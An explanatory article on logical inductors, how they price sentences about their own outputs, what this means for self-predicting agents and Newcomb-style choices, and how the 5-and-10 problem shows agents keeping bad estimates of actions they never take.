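# What logical inductors can predict about themselves, and why agents built on them explore at random

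## Logical inductors and agents that use them to choose

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the idea in *Logical Induction* (2016). The statements include ones about what computer programs will output, and those programs include the inductor itself and any agent (a program that chooses between actions) that consults it. This makes logical inductors a convenient setting for an old puzzle in decision theory about how an agent should reason about its own choice before making it. The obvious rule is for the agent to estimate how well things will go if it takes each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. But an agent that follows this rule can hold on to bad estimates of actions it never takes.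 The usual fix is exploration, which means occasionally taking an action for some reason other than its expected value.

### Uncertainty about the result of a computation

Garrabrant and colleagues start with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs can still be unsure of the output. The input may depend on a coin toss that the person did not see, in which case somebody has to look at the coin. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and the person has not done the calculation. The second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty, and it can be resolved by thinking for longer, without observing anything new.

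Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A true mathematical statement follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", and a reasoner who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be logically omniscient, meaning that it has already worked out every consequence of what it knows. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this problem by 1950.

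### Sentences as one-dollar shares

Logical induction uses a market to assign probabilities to sentences in a formal language, without assuming omniscience. Each sentence φ has a share that pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Each day the inductor posts a price between zero and one dollar for every sentence, and it has to buy or sell at that price. The price on day n, written P_n(φ), serves as its probability for φ. For example, if the price for Goldbach's conjecture is 98 cents, the inductor is 98 percent confident that the conjecture is true.

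The deductive process settles the bets. It is a program that publishes a finite, growing list of proved sentences, written D_n for the list on day n. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. This process is slow, and a good inductor gets ahead of it by putting high prices on sentences long before their proofs appear.

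Traders bet against the inductor. A trader is a betting strategy whose time to write its orders on day n is limited by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰, and so can't grow as fast as 2ⁿ. The orders can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. A trader can profit without estimating whether φ is true. For example, one trader that Garrabrant and colleagues describe compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", which means the same thing. If φ is cheaper by some amount δ, the trader buys δ shares of φ and sells δ shares of "not not φ". If φ is more expensive, it does the reverse. It profits from the inconsistency between the two prices, whatever φ means.

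Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process proves the sentence on day t, the trader has never had more than 50 cents times t at stake, and each later purchase makes a guaranteed profit of 50 cents. The trader exploits the market, meaning that its possible losses are bounded while its possible gains grow without limit.

The formal definition also covers shares that have not paid out. It values the trader's holdings on day n under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything in D_n. The trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days and all such assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A trader can therefore profit even from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. For example, suppose φ and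 ψ are both unprovable but "φ or ψ" is provable. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 altogether. Once the deductive process has proved "φ or ψ", the bundle is worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment, and a trader who can keep buying at those prices exploits the market.

A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. The criterion weakens an older standard, that a reasoner should never accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by arguing that anyone who breaks them will accept one. That standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker who knows just one theorem that the reasoner doesn't can offer such bets. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore count only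 bookmakers who can find their bets in polynomial time and whose winnings grow without limit. *Logical Induction*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where researchers posted much of the later work, summarizes good beliefs as those that are computationally hard to win bets against.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same work, that polynomial time is a convenient choice that matters little. A smaller class of traders gives a faster inductor that misses more patterns.

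### Why traders must respond smoothly to prices

Another important restriction is that traders' orders must vary continuously with prices, so that a very small change in a price makes only a small change in an order. This is needed because orders and prices depend on each other. Orders on day n depend on that day's prices, and the inductor sets those prices by working out which orders they will attract.

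The paradoxical sentence χ states that its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true, so a share is worth a dollar and a trader should buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and a trader should sell. If traders could switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, they could profit at any price the inductor posted.

Because its trades must vary continuously with the price, a trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling. It might, for example, buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and move evenly from one to the other in between. At 50 cents it does nothing, so the inductor can post that price and lose nothing to it. In effect, the trader responds to prices only with finite precision. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that any market needs something like this restriction to be accurate about its own prices.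 The price of a sentence such as χ gets closer and closer to the threshold.

With many sentences and many traders at once, the safe prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point where it was. The inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues construct uses the theorem every day:

1. It merges the strategies of a growing number of traders into a single "trading firm", with a budget for each trader and smaller weights for those further down the list.
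2. It searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

Those gains total less than a dollar over all days. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm could too. The firm cannot, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

### What the guarantees cover

The criterion and the results that follow from it concern what happens over infinitely many days. Most of the results are about sequences of sentences, one for each day. For example, suppose a very slow program, prg, always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The nth sentence is "prg(n) outputs 0, 1 or 2", which is quick to write even if prg(n) would take very long to run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1, however long the deductive process will need to confirm it. If the price kept falling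 short of 1, a trader could repeatedly buy a share for less than a dollar, wait for the proof and collect the dollar. Where the truth follows no pattern that a strategy of this kind can detect, the price tends instead to the frequency with which the sentences are true. The price of "The nth digit of π is a 7" ends up near 10 percent, provided that the digits are hard to predict.

None of this guarantees anything about a particular day. If every price on day 23 were set to zero, the market would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite sum from one day of bad prices.

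There is also no program that can compute, for each sentence and each margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether any sentence φ is provable by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of φ. The other goes through every margin, looking for a day after the computed one on which the price of φ is still further than that margin from 1. If φ has a proof, the first search succeeds. If φ has none, its price tends to something below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability in a theory strong enough to describe programs.

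An inductor therefore "learns" something if its errors vanish as n grows, but there is no general way to compute how large n has to be. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction from observations, which no computer can run but has still been useful as a model. Anything proved about an agent built on a logical inductor likewise describes how an idealized agent behaves as n grows.

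### From prices to choices

The output of a deterministic program is a mathematical fact, so the inductor's market can price sentences about an agent's decisions. *What Would I Do?* (Garrabrant, 2020) uses this to build several small programs that predict themselves. Let A_n be the program an agent runs on day n, and let its output be either left or right. Then "A_n = left" is a sentence of arithmetic, true or false just as a sentence about a digit of π is, and the inductor assigns it a price, P_n("A_n = left"). Writing the sentence down doesn't require running A_n, and the deductive process can settle the bet later by working through the run.

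A_n can also use the prices. P_n is computable, so the agent can compute it as one of its steps, and a standard result called the recursion theorem allows a program to refer to its own text. Each day the inductor fixes all its prices, and the agent then reads them and acts. The price of "A_n = left" is therefore a forecast of a run that has not finished.

To compare actions, the agent needs to know what to expect on the assumption that it takes each of them. Garrabrant and colleagues define conditional probability in nearly the usual way:

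P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ), or 1 if that ratio exceeds 1.

The cap matters on early days, when the inductor may not have learned how "and" works for these sentences. If "φ and ψ" is priced at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, the uncapped ratio is 1,200 percent. When P_n(ψ) is zero, the definition sets the conditional probability to 1, mostly to keep the theorems tidy. Prices conditioned on a fixed sentence ψ also form a logical inductor, for the original axioms with ψ added. This result is reassuring when ψ is consistent with the axioms but nearly useless when they refute ψ, because the enlarged set then contradicts itself.

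Next comes utility, the number that measures how well the day went for the agent. Let U_n be the utility on day n, on a scale from 0 to 1. Like A_n it is the result of some computation, possibly a long one. The inductor's expectation of it is an average of n prices:

E_n(U_n) = (1/n) × [P_n("U_n > 0") + P_n("U_n > 1/n") + … + P_n("U_n > (n − 1)/n")].

If the four prices on day 4 are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the expectation is 0.6. On early days the prices of incompatible values of U_n can add up to more than 1, so the seemingly more natural method of multiplying each possible value by the price of the sentence that U_n has that value could give a result outside the scale. Replacing every price in the formula with the price conditional on "A_n = a" gives the conditional expectation E_n(U_n | A_n = a), the utility the inductor expects on the assumption that the agent takes action a.

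The basic choice rule is then a single line:

A_n = the action a for which E_n(U_n | A_n = a) is highest,

with some fixed order for breaking ties. If the conditional expectations are 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, the agent outputs left.

The year before *Logical Induction*, Soares and Fallenstein considered an algorithm of this kind in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). It compared policies, which are rules that fix the action as a function of what the agent later observes, and evaluated each one conditional on the logical statement that the agent outputs it. They also saw the difficulty, which is that a deterministic agent outputs only one policy, so evaluating any other means conditioning on a false statement, which may well have probability zero.

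Logical uncertainty eases the problem, at least for a while. A mathematician asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false could give a sensible answer about elliptic curves. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, strict logic allows any answer, because everything follows from a contradiction. An agent that has not yet worked out its own output is in a position much like the mathematician's in 1993. Garrabrant and colleagues had intuitive reasons to expect an inductor's prices to be reasonable before the agent works out its output, but they had not proved this. The prices can in fact stay wrong for actions that the agent never takes.

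### Newcomb's problem

Choosing by conditional expectation is controversial even when the prices are sensible. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes a version in which a Predictor examines a participant, who then faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if the Predictor expected the participant to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the participant to take both. The Predictor fills the boxes before the participant chooses, and the participant believes that the prediction is probably right.

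| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Causal decision theory recommends the action whose effects are best, holding fixed whatever the action cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there, whereas causal decision theory recommends taking both. The choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, and taking both brings in $1,000 more in either column of the table.

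The two theories can conflict even if the Predictor is not very good. Suppose it is right with probability R, whichever choice the participant makes. Then the conditional expectation is R × $1,000,000 for taking one box and (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for taking both. Taking one box has the higher expectation when R is above 0.5005.

The basic choice rule conditions on the action, so it has the form of evidential decision theory. Neal favours causal decision theory and would take both boxes from any Predictor that relies on statistical patterns in how people choose, but makes an exception for one that simulates the participant's thoughts. Participants then cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation, and the simulation's choice causes the box to be filled or left empty, so both theories favour taking one box. Neal's participants are human, and simulating their thoughts is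 far beyond present technology. But if the agent is a short deterministic program, a Predictor with a copy of the program and enough time can run it.

### A program that does the opposite

Some agents, however, are designed to defeat prediction. Suppose a program F reads the text of any program that outputs left or right and always returns a prediction of that program's output. Another program, D, can run F on D's own text and output the opposite direction, so F's prediction about D is always wrong. Improving F does not help, because D then runs the improved version. Alan Turing used the same trick to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program eventually halts.

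The argument works only if D can run F to the end. If F takes more computing time than D has, D cannot use F's prediction, and F may predict D correctly.

A logically omniscient agent cannot avoid the problem this way. An omniscient D would know its output in advance and then, following its instructions, produce the other one. Oesterheld and Demski (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, point out that assuming omniscience leads to contradictions once the agent's surroundings can contain a description of the agent. They add that this is the normal situation in game theory, where the other players predict what the agent will do.

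A logical inductor gives prices, so it does not have to commit to left or right. In the first of Garrabrant's self-predicting programs, A_n looks up P_n("A_n = left"), outputs left if the price is below 50 cents, and outputs right otherwise. The sentence "A_n = left" is therefore paradoxical in the same way as χ, because it is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. If the price is 30 cents, the program outputs left and a share in the sentence is worth a dollar. If the price is 70 cents, it outputs right and the share is worth nothing. The price always misses the true value by at least 50 cents, and the miss is smallest when the price is exactly 50 cents.

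## What a logical inductor can and cannot learn about its own outputs

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to price most statements about its own prices correctly by the day those statements describe. A sentence such as "A_n = left" is harder when its truth depends on which side of a threshold its own price falls, as it does for a program that does the opposite of its own forecast. The inductor learns a price for such a sentence that no trader can exploit, but it cannot tell on the day itself whether the sentence is true.

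### Statements about today's prices

A logical inductor that prices a sentence φ_n on each day n must also price the sentence "the price of φ_n on day n is between 0.6 and 0.7". It may price this second sentence badly on any given day, because it may not yet have learned how the sentence depends on the price of φ_n, but it can't keep making the same mistake forever.

The Introspection theorem makes this exact. Start with sentences φ_n that a program can write out in polynomial time. Choose lower and upper limits a_n and b_n, which may themselves vary continuously with the market's prices. Then choose a margin δ_n > 0 that shrinks to zero and that a program can also compute in polynomial time. There is always an error ε_n > 0, likewise shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

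- if P_n(φ_n) is between a_n + δ_n and b_n − δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") > 1 − ε_n;
- if P_n(φ_n) is outside the range from a_n − δ_n to b_n + δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") < ε_n.

Suppose the limits are 0.6 and 0.7, the margin is 0.01, and the day is late. If the price of φ_n is 0.65, the inductor is nearly certain that the price is between the limits, and if the price is 0.50, it is nearly certain that the price is not. If the price is 0.603, the theorem guarantees nothing, because that price is within 0.01 of a limit. The margin can be very small on late days, but it is never zero.

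The margin comes from the rule that traders must respond smoothly to prices. The proof uses a trader that buys the sentence "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n" only when the price of φ_n is between a_n and b_n. It buys a full share when the price is well inside these limits, steadily less as the price approaches either one, and nothing at the limit itself. The trader therefore never buys a false sentence, and it would exploit the market if the inductor kept undervaluing the true ones. Close to a limit, though, its orders are too small to correct a bad price.

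A second theorem, Expectations of Probabilities, is about the size of a price. For the same kind of sequence,

P_n(φ_n) − E_n("P_n(φ_n)") tends to 0 as n grows.

The first term is the price itself. The second is the inductor's expectation of that same price, treated as the output of a long computation. Suppose the price of φ_100 on day 100 is 0.62. The expectation is the average price of the hundred sentences "P_100(φ_100) > 0", "P_100(φ_100) > 0.01", up to "P_100(φ_100) > 0.99". The first 62 are true and the other 38 are false. If the inductor has learned this by day 100, the average is close to 0.62. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a matching result for expectations, so the inductor also learns what utility it currently expects.

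An inductor can therefore estimate the price that an agent is about to read, with an error that goes to zero. This is enough to predict what most agents will do. If A_n goes left whenever the price of some unrelated sentence is below 50 cents, and that price is 30 cents, the inductor can work out that A_n will go left. This method fails for the agent that does the opposite of its forecast, because the price it reads ends up so close to the threshold that even a small error can put the estimate on the wrong side.

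### Trusting later prices

The inductor also forms expectations about prices it has not yet set. Let f(n) be some later day, such as n + 1 or 2ⁿ. The only requirement is that f(n) is greater than n and that a program can compute it in time polynomial in f(n). Garrabrant and colleagues call f a deferral function. The theorem called No Expected Net Update states that

P_n(φ_n) − E_n("P_f(n)(φ_n)") tends to 0 as n grows.

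Today's price is the inductor's current expectation of the later price. Ordinary probability has the same property. A detective who is sure that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of the butler's guilt should be convinced already. Prices can still change. A sentence about a distant digit of π may cost 10 cents today, although its price will eventually be either a dollar or nothing. If the inductor gives the dollar a 10 percent chance, the expected later price is still 10 cents.

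Self-Trust goes further and concerns whether later prices deserve belief. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later price φ_n above p, it should now think φ_n at least p likely on that supposition. The exact statement needs two pieces of notation. Let 1(φ_n) be 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. Let I_n be a number that measures how clearly the later price P_f(n)(φ_n) exceeds a threshold p_n. It is 0 if the later price is at or below p_n and 1 if the later price is above p_n + δ_n. In between it rises in a straight line. Then

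E_n("1(φ_n) × I_n") ≳ p_n × E_n("I_n"),

where ≳ means that the left side falls short of the right by at most an amount that vanishes as n grows. For example, let p_n be 0.95, and suppose φ_n costs only 30 cents today. If the inductor expects I_n to be 0.2, it must expect the product on the left to be at least about 0.19. Dividing 0.19 by 0.2 gives 0.95. So the inductor doubts φ_n today, but on the supposition that it will later be confident of φ_n, it is confident now.

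The theorem needs the sloping measure I_n because it would be false with a sharp cutoff. Let λ_n be the sentence "the price of λ_n on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, λ_n is false. The inductor learns this, so the price of "λ_n is true and its later price is at least 0.5" tends to zero. A sharp version of Self-Trust would require that price to be at least half the probability that the later price is 0.5 or more, but that probability need not tend to zero.

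The sloping version avoids the problem because the later price of λ_n will be extremely close to 0.5. Even if the price is above 0.5, the excess is only a tiny fraction of δ_n, so I_n is almost zero and the inequality requires almost nothing. The inductor can then trust its later prices in general without trusting them on paradoxes, which Garrabrant and colleagues describe as the behaviour one would want. It gives λ_n a very low probability on the supposition that the later price is exactly 0.5, but a probability of roughly 0.5 on the supposition that the later price is extremely close to 0.5.

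### Why the price of a paradoxical sentence goes to its threshold

The theorem behind this is called Paradox Resistance. For a fraction p between 0 and 1 and each day n, let χ_n be a sentence that the axioms prove equivalent to "P_n(χ_n) < p". Such sentences exist by Gödel's diagonal lemma. By the theorem, P_n(χ_n) tends to p as n grows.

The proof has two cases. Suppose the price is below p by more than some fixed ε > 0 on infinitely many days. On each of those days χ_n is true, so a trader could exploit the market by buying one share at a time and waiting for it to pay out before buying the next. If the price is instead above p by more than ε on infinitely many days, χ_n is false on those days, and a trader that sells shares profits on every sale. The price must therefore eventually stay within ε of p, however small ε is.

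Real traders have to approximate these strategies with orders that vary smoothly. In the full proof, the trader's order on day n grows from nothing at p to a full share at a distance of 1/n from p. The argument also works with a distance as small as 2⁻ⁿ, because a trader needs only about n binary digits to write that number. So from some day onwards, the price is within 2⁻ⁿ of the threshold. If day 100 is late enough for this to hold, the price that day agrees with the threshold to about 30 decimal places.

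The price has to come so close to p because a trader that can tell which side of p the price is on always has a profitable trade. Suppose p = 0.8. If χ_n costs 70 cents, it is true, and a buyer makes 30 cents on each share. If it costs 90 cents, it is false, and a seller keeps the 90 cents. Moving the price closer to 80 cents does little to reduce these profits. At 79 cents a buyer still makes 21 cents, and at 81 cents a seller makes 81. With an ordinary sentence, a trader has less to gain as the price approaches the right value, but here the profits remain large because the share's value drops from a dollar to nothing when the price reaches 80 cents.

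Only the limited precision of their orders stops the traders from exploiting the inductor's price. The price is so close to 80 cents that none of them can respond differently depending on whether it is just below or just above 80 cents.

For a trader in that position, a share of χ_n at 80 cents is a gamble. It gains 20 cents if the price turns out to be just below the threshold and loses 80 cents if it does not. The gamble is fair if the price is below the threshold four times out of five:

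0.8 × 20 cents − 0.2 × 80 cents = 0.

Traders would buy χ_n and push its price up if they could see that the price would be below the threshold more than 80 percent of the time, and they would sell and push it down if they could see that it would be below less often. So χ_n looks 80 percent likely to be true to anyone with a trader's resources.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely the person thinks this claim is: at ten o'clock tomorrow, the person will give the claim itself a probability below 80 percent. As ten o'clock approaches, the person has a reason to lower their probability if they become confident that the claim is true, since a probability above 80 percent would make it false, and a reason to raise it if they become confident that the claim is false. They end up so close to 80 percent that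 they can't tell whether the scanner will show a probability above or below it.

### The smallest possible error

Garrabrant's agent goes left exactly when P_n("A_n = left") is below 1/2. The threshold p is therefore 1/2, and the price tends to 1/2. No forecast that this agent reads can do better, even though an inductor that had learned nothing could also set the price at 1/2.

A common measure of a forecast's accuracy is its squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for left, 0 for right). If the agent reads a forecast q, the squared error is (1 − q)² when q is below 1/2 and q² otherwise. The error is therefore at least 0.25, and equals 0.25 only when q is 1/2. This holds on every round and for every predictor, even one with unlimited computing power, because the bound follows from the agent's rule alone.

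A predictor that posts exactly 1/2 every day has the smallest possible error, but traders can exploit it. The agent then goes right every day, so a trader could sell "A_n = left" for 50 cents each time and never have to pay out. To avoid this, the inductor's prices must fall on both sides of 1/2. Its squared error is then slightly above 0.25 and tends to 0.25.

The difference is much larger for an agent with a different threshold, one that goes left exactly when the price of "A_n = left" is below 0.8.

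| Price | What the agent does | Squared error | Winning trade, per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | goes left | 0.09 | buy, gain 30 cents |
| 0.79 | goes left | 0.0441 | buy, gain 21 cents |
| 0.80 | goes right | 0.64 | sell, gain 80 cents |
| 0.90 | goes right | 0.81 | sell, gain 90 cents |

A predictor that minimized only squared error would post a price just below 0.8 every day. The agent would always go left, and the squared error would be about 0.2² = 0.04. But a trader could buy a share every day for just under 80 cents and always collect a dollar. The predictor would also be badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities wouldn't match how often things happen, since it would give left a probability of about 80 percent when the agent goes left every time.

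A logical inductor can't do this. Its price is also very close to 0.8, but sometimes on the upper side. When the agent goes left on 80 percent of days, the average squared error is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16.

That is four times the error of the predictor that traders can exploit. In general, the unexploitable price has an average error of p × (1 − p) when the agent goes left on a fraction p of days. If p is above 1/2, a predictor that always stays just below the threshold has an average error close to (1 − p)². The two errors are equal only at p = 1/2.

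The two standards lead to different forecasts because the forecast changes the event. When an outcome is fixed in advance, a predictor can lower its squared error only by getting closer to the truth. Here it can also lower its error by choosing the price that makes the agent easy to predict. The logical induction criterion penalizes that choice, because a trader takes the agent's rule as given and profits from any regularity in what the agent does.

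### Who can predict the agent

These bounds apply only to a forecast that the agent reads before it acts. The philosophical essay *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) gives a human example, in which a machine predicts people's next actions with 99 percent accuracy. One of its subjects, Bob, does the opposite of whatever he is told he will probably do. The machine predicts Bob as accurately as it predicts other people until the researchers show him its prediction. The same contradiction arises between the predictor F and the program D that runs it. The essay suggests accepting that some predictions of this kind are impossible, because the prediction is one of the causes of what Bob does.

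Garrabrant's agent is a deterministic program, so anyone with enough time can run the inductor for day n, read off the exact price of "A_n = left" and check whether it is below 1/2. The traders can't do this on day n because their time is only polynomial in n and their orders can't switch abruptly when the price crosses 1/2. A machine with more time can, which matters when an agent of this kind faces a predictor stronger than itself.

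The inductor itself learns the value of A_n later, once the deductive process has worked through the run of A_n and published the result. The price of "A_n = left" then moves towards a dollar or towards zero. Garrabrant and colleagues point out in their shorter account that the price of any single sentence must converge, because if it kept swinging back and forth, a trader could buy whenever it was low and sell whenever it was high.

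If the inductor on day n prices a sentence about the agent's output on a much later day, that price also tends to 1/2. This follows from a theorem called Preemptive Learning. Roughly, if the prices of a sequence of sentences will all eventually pass through a certain value, the inductor learns to assign that value early. For large n, the price of "A_n = left" is therefore typically near 1/2 before day n and almost exactly 1/2 on day n, and it goes to 0 or 1 some time afterwards.

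### How often the agent goes left

It is tempting to conclude that an agent with threshold p behaves like a biased coin and goes left on a fraction p of days. The theorems support a weaker conclusion. Garrabrant and colleagues measure the inductor's bias up to day n by

[w_1 × (P_1(φ_1) − T_1) + … + w_n × (P_n(φ_n) − T_n)] / (w_1 + … + w_n),

where T_i is 1 if φ_i is a theorem and 0 if it is not. The weights w_i are between 0 and 1 and pick out the days of interest. A rule that gives even days a weight of 1 and odd days a weight of 0, for instance, measures the bias on even days. The weights may depend on prices, provided that they vary continuously and a trader would have time to compute them, and they must add up to infinity.

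By the Recurring Unbiasedness theorem, this measure of bias has 0 as a limit point if the axioms can prove or refute every φ_n, as they can for the outputs of programs that finish. This means the measure comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, so if it converges, it converges to zero.

If every weight is 1, the average price tends to p because the price itself does. The proportion of days on which the agent has gone left therefore comes arbitrarily close to p infinitely often. The same is true of the even days, or of any other subset that such weights can select. But between those times the proportion may move away from p and stay away for a very long time.

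Garrabrant and colleagues show how this can happen with sentences that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster state that the same very distant digit of π is even, so they are either all true or all false. Each cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined, so the proportion of true sentences so far is at least 90 percent after a true cluster and at most about 10 percent after a false one. A reasoner that can't compute the digits should still give each sentence a probability of 50 percent, which will differ from the proportion of true sentences by about 40 percentage points or more at the end of every cluster. This bias is near zero only when the proportion happens to cross one half.

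An agent with a threshold of 1/2 might likewise go left every day from the millionth to the billionth. Traders would not profit if they could not foresee the run and its early results arrived too late to use. Such runs make no difference to the average squared error when the threshold is 1/2, because the error is close to 0.25 whichever way the agent goes. With a threshold of 0.8, the error is about 0.04 on each day the agent goes left and about 0.64 on each day it goes right, so a long run can move the average far from 0.16 before it returns.

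The guarantee is stronger when each selected result is available before the inductor has to assign a probability to the next selected sentence. This happens if the weights are positive only on days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, where f is a strictly increasing deferral function, and a program can determine whether the sentence for day f(n) is true in time proportional to f(n + 1). Under these conditions, the bias converges to zero by the Unbiasedness From Feedback theorem.

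Suppose that working out the agent's output on day n takes 2ⁿ steps. Days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, where each is 2 to the power of the one before, are far enough apart. The proportion of lefts on those days converges to p, because if the agent went left too often on them, a trader could notice in time and start buying. The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence on the days in between, which are nearly all of the days.

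The traders therefore cannot predict the agent's choices, but those choices need not be independent from day to day, the way coin tosses are. Their unpredictability is enough for an agent to explore using self-prediction, though it may make the same choice many days in a row, which affects how soon it learns.

### Whether a chooser can predict its own choice

Some philosophers deny that an agent can rationally assign a probability to an act while still deciding whether to perform it. Wolfgang Spohn argues that such a probability is useless because the agent will choose the act it likes best, however probable that act is. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) adds an argument about betting. Suppose an agent prefers a to b and is offered a bet that pays a dollar if it does a. The agent can take the bet and then do a, so any price up to a dollar is acceptable. If its probability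 for a is the price at which it would bet, it is already certain to do a, and b is no longer an option. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek replies that betting prices are a bad measure of probability when the bet affects the event. For example, a person offered a million dollars to fall asleep tonight becomes less likely to fall asleep. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) defend a version of the thesis but think that much of the dispute is about the word "credence". They compare a deliberating agent to an airport arrivals board that shows no time while its flaps are turning. Levi's argument doesn't rule out an inductor's prices, because the traders who bet on "A_n = left" don't choose the agent's action, and Levi accepts probabilities for acts that the bettor doesn't control. Spohn's objection also fails for the basic choice rule. As Hájek notes of evidential decision theory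 in its usual form, conditioning on an act requires dividing by its probability, so the agent can't compare its options without using P_n("A_n = a").

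## Why the agent misjudges actions it never takes

Dividing by P_n("A_n = a") does little harm while the agent still takes action a occasionally. But if the agent settles on one action, the prices of sentences saying it takes the others go to zero, and the conditional expectations it uses to compare actions become ratios of two tiny prices for those it never takes. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that the agent can then keep choosing the worse of two actions forever, even in a problem where the right choice is obvious.

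### The 5-and-10 problem

Each day the agent outputs either 5 or 10, and its utility is a tenth of that number, U_n = A_n/10. Outputting 5 earns 0.5 and outputting 10 earns 1. The agent uses the basic choice rule:

A_n = 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and 10 otherwise.

Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor for which the agent ends up outputting 5 every day. This rules out the proof we would like, that the agent ends up outputting 10 every day for any logical inductor. The construction is close to the standard one, except that a single trader starts with most of the wealth. The criterion allows this because it does not restrict how wealth is divided at the start.

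This enforcing trader uses conditional contracts, which are bets that become void if their condition turns out to be false. Traders can build them out of ordinary shares. Suppose "A_n = 10" costs 10 cents and "A_n = 10 and U_n > 0.9" costs 6 cents, so that the conditional probability of a utility above 0.9 is 60 percent. To bet that this is too high, the trader sells one share of the longer sentence for 6 cents and spends the money on 0.6 shares of the shorter one. There are three possible results:

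- If the agent outputs 5, both sentences are false and the trader gains and loses nothing.
- If the agent outputs 10 and the utility is above 0.9, the trader owes a dollar, collects 60 cents and so loses 40 cents.
- If the agent outputs 10 and the utility is 0.9 or less, the trader collects 60 cents and owes nothing.

The last case can't occur here, because outputting 10 always earns 1. The trader would therefore lose money on this contract every time the agent output 10. But the agent never does, because each day goes as follows:

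1. The enforcing trader spends its wealth on contracts that hold the conditional expectation for 5 at about 0.5 and the one for 10 at about 0. The other traders don't have enough money to move either figure much.
2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and outputs 5.
3. The deductive process publishes the results, A_n = 5 and U_n = 0.5. The contracts on 5 were accurate, so the trader loses nothing on them, and the contracts on 10 are void.
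4. The trader has its money back and makes the same bets the next day.

The last step requires the results for day n to be available by day n + 1. If they take longer, the trader can bet on days far enough apart that each result arrives before the next bet, and the agent makes the mistake on those days.

The trick works only for pessimistic bets. If a trader held the expectation for a bad action too high, the agent would take that action, the contracts would settle, and the trader would lose money each time until it could no longer influence the price. A trader that holds the expectation for a good action too low loses nothing, because the agent never takes that action.

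### Why this does not violate the induction criterion

No polynomial-time trader exploits this market. Many traders may bet, correctly, that 10 would earn 1, and the contracts they want are extremely cheap. But those contracts are void every day, so the traders just get their money back. The enforcing trader doesn't profit either.

The inductor also correctly predicts everything that actually happens. The price of "A_n = 5" tends to 1, because these sentences are all true and a program can write them out quickly. The price of "A_n = 10" tends to 0, and so does the price of "A_n = 10 and U_n > 0.9". But the theorems about these prices don't determine the ratio of the two prices that tend to 0.

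Suppose, for example, that "A_n = 10" costs 1/n² dollars, and that each of the sentences "A_n = 10 and U_n > 0", "A_n = 10 and U_n > 1/n" and so on costs 1/n³ dollars. All of these sentences are false and all of their prices tend to zero. Each conditional probability is 1/n, so the conditional expectation for 10 is also 1/n. On day 100 it is 0.01, when it should be 1, and it gets worse from there. A trader could sell a share of "A_n = 10" every day and never have to pay out, but its total income would be

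1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ $1.64.

That is a bounded gain, so it does not count as exploitation.

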